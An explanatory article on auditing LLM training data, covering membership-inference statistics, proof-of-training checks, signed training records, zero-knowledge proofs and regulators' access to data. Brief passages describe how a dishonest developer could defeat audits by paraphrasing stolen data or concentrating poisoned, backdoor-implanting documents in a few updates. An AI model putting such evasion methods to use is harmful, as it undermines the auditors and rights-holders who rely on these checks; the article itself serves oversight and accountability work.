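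In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) compare each document with documents they know the developer didn't use for training. They divide the documents into chunks and combine several measures, including perplexity, into one score per chunk. Then they calculate p, roughly the share of chunks from unused documents that score at least as high. A p of 0.001 means that only about one in a thousand chunks from unused documents scores as high as this one, which suggests that the model was trained on it.

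The model may have memorized only a few passages of a long document, and a simple average would hide them. The researchers therefore convert each passage's p-value, p, to cot(πp) before averaging. This turns 0.001 into about 318, 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into about −3, so one passage with strong signs of memorization can outweigh a hundred ordinary ones.

To limit false accusations, the auditor ranks the whole document against a second set of unused documents. If that set has 99 documents, an unused document would have only a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of them. The auditor chooses an acceptable error rate before running the test.

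Even a 1% error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 papers, of which a developer used 1,000. At this error rate, the method detected 15.6% of the scientific papers used in training. It would therefore correctly flag 156 papers and wrongly flag 90, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. To produce a list of suspects, Niu and colleagues use a stricter procedure that keeps the expected share of false accusations below a chosen limit, which they set at 10%.

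| Documents tested | Training stage | Training documents detected at a 1% error rate | Training documents on the stricter list, when half the collection was training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 15.6% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic educational text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% | About 75% |

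Outsiders can more easily show that a developer trained on part of a collection than identify which documents it used. When a model had trained on half the scientific papers in a collection, a test of the whole collection detected this about 75% of the time if the collection had 30 papers and 100% of the time if it had 100. A publisher could therefore have good evidence against a developer, but a novelist with one book would probably have none.

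These results depend on having suitable unused documents for comparison. If all of them are newer than the suspect documents, the older ones may look like training data only because the model was trained on more text about the same subjects. One of the paper's datasets has this problem, since it treats books published by 2021 as likely training data and books from 2023 as unused. In the medical test, a comparison set with too many long answers raised the share of false accusations above the 10% limit in some cases.

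The auditor also needs the probability the model assigns to each token, which many commercial services don't provide, and a few documents they already know were or weren't in the training data. A dishonest developer can make membership inference fail by paraphrasing stolen data before fine-tuning on it, as Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*.

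A negative result is very weak evidence that a model did not train on a document. At the 1% error rate, the test missed more than four-fifths of the scientific papers the model had trained on, so a developer could not use the test to prove that they had left something out.

### Proving which data a model was trained on

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines proof of training data as a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a particular model. It requires the developer to hand over the data in the order it was used, the training code, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

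The verifier can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training on the next stretch of data, and check whether the result closely matches the next checkpoint. Doing this for the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier also uses a test that takes less. A model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the next checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data listed for that stretch, the developer probably trained on something else. The developer must also commit in advance to the random numbers that set the model's starting parameters and the order of the data, which makes it harder to invent a false history afterwards.

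These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used for training. But the developer has to trust the verifier with its data and model, and the checks will almost certainly miss a change to a few documents. The memory test is also better at showing that the listed data was used than at showing that no other data was used, which is the evidence the novelist needs.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records training as it happens. At each update, the system stores compact fingerprints of the data and the model in a signed chain of records. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. If each dishonest update has an independent 1% chance of being repeated, the chance of catching at least one of k such updates is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 1% for a single update and 95% for 300.

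By this calculation, 250 poisoned documents spread over 250 updates would have a 92% chance of being detected. The main tests also spread the undeclared data evenly. Someone who put it all into a few updates would be more likely to avoid detection, although the tests don't show whether the resulting backdoor would survive the rest of training.

A verifier can also ask whether a particular text was in the data. The fingerprints match exact text, so they would find a copied test question but presumably not a paraphrase.

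For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. A university could afford that overhead, but it would be expensive for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and nobody has shown that it stays the same at that scale. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers, which a determined company with skilled engineers might be able to do.

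Secure hardware could replace that assumption. Some processors have a protected area that can prove to an outsider which program is running inside it, even if the computer's owner is dishonest. But most widely available ones are ordinary processors, and large models need graphics processors, so *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes training entirely inside the protected area as often impractical. It proposes keeping the records and checks there and doing the heavy calculations outside.

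### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it had trained a model on a particular dataset without showing anyone the dataset or the model.

Computing time is the main obstacle to proving how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network far smaller than today's language models. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps in sequence would take nearly three years. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation by proving only the fine-tuning of a small set of added parameters.

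Liang and colleagues' method proves how well a finished model predicts text, rather than how it was trained. The developer first commits to the model, so it can't swap in another one later. The auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove. The proof doesn't show which data produced the model, but it could still help with membership inference, because the auditor would get trustworthy prediction scores from a company that won't release its model.

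*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, the proposal closest to what the novelist needs. The developer commits to the dataset and the model, and proves that training on that dataset produced that model. Auditors can later ask questions about the committed data. This would provide the assurance missing from the OpenMined demonstration, because a developer couldn't delete the embarrassing documents between training and the search. However, it still requires the computation needed to prove training.

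None of these methods can show that the developer had a right to the data, any more than an audit trail can.

### Whether regulators and auditors can see the data

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

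The Commission can use these powers to demand the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep on where their training data came from, how they obtained, selected and cleaned it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources. It can therefore ask about many of the decisions that Orr says public summaries do not show. Developers of open-source models are exempt from keeping this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

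It is less clear whether the Commission could search the training data itself. The Act's provision on evaluating models mentions access to the model and its source code but not to the training data. The Commission can also request additional information to check compliance, but a developer might dispute whether that includes a copy of the data or the right to search it.

Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, Reuters reported that month. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It is not yet clear whether the auditors will examine training data. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could require developers to record fingerprints of their data during training. An auditor who arrives after training can search any files the company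 provides, but would struggle to confirm that the model was trained on them.
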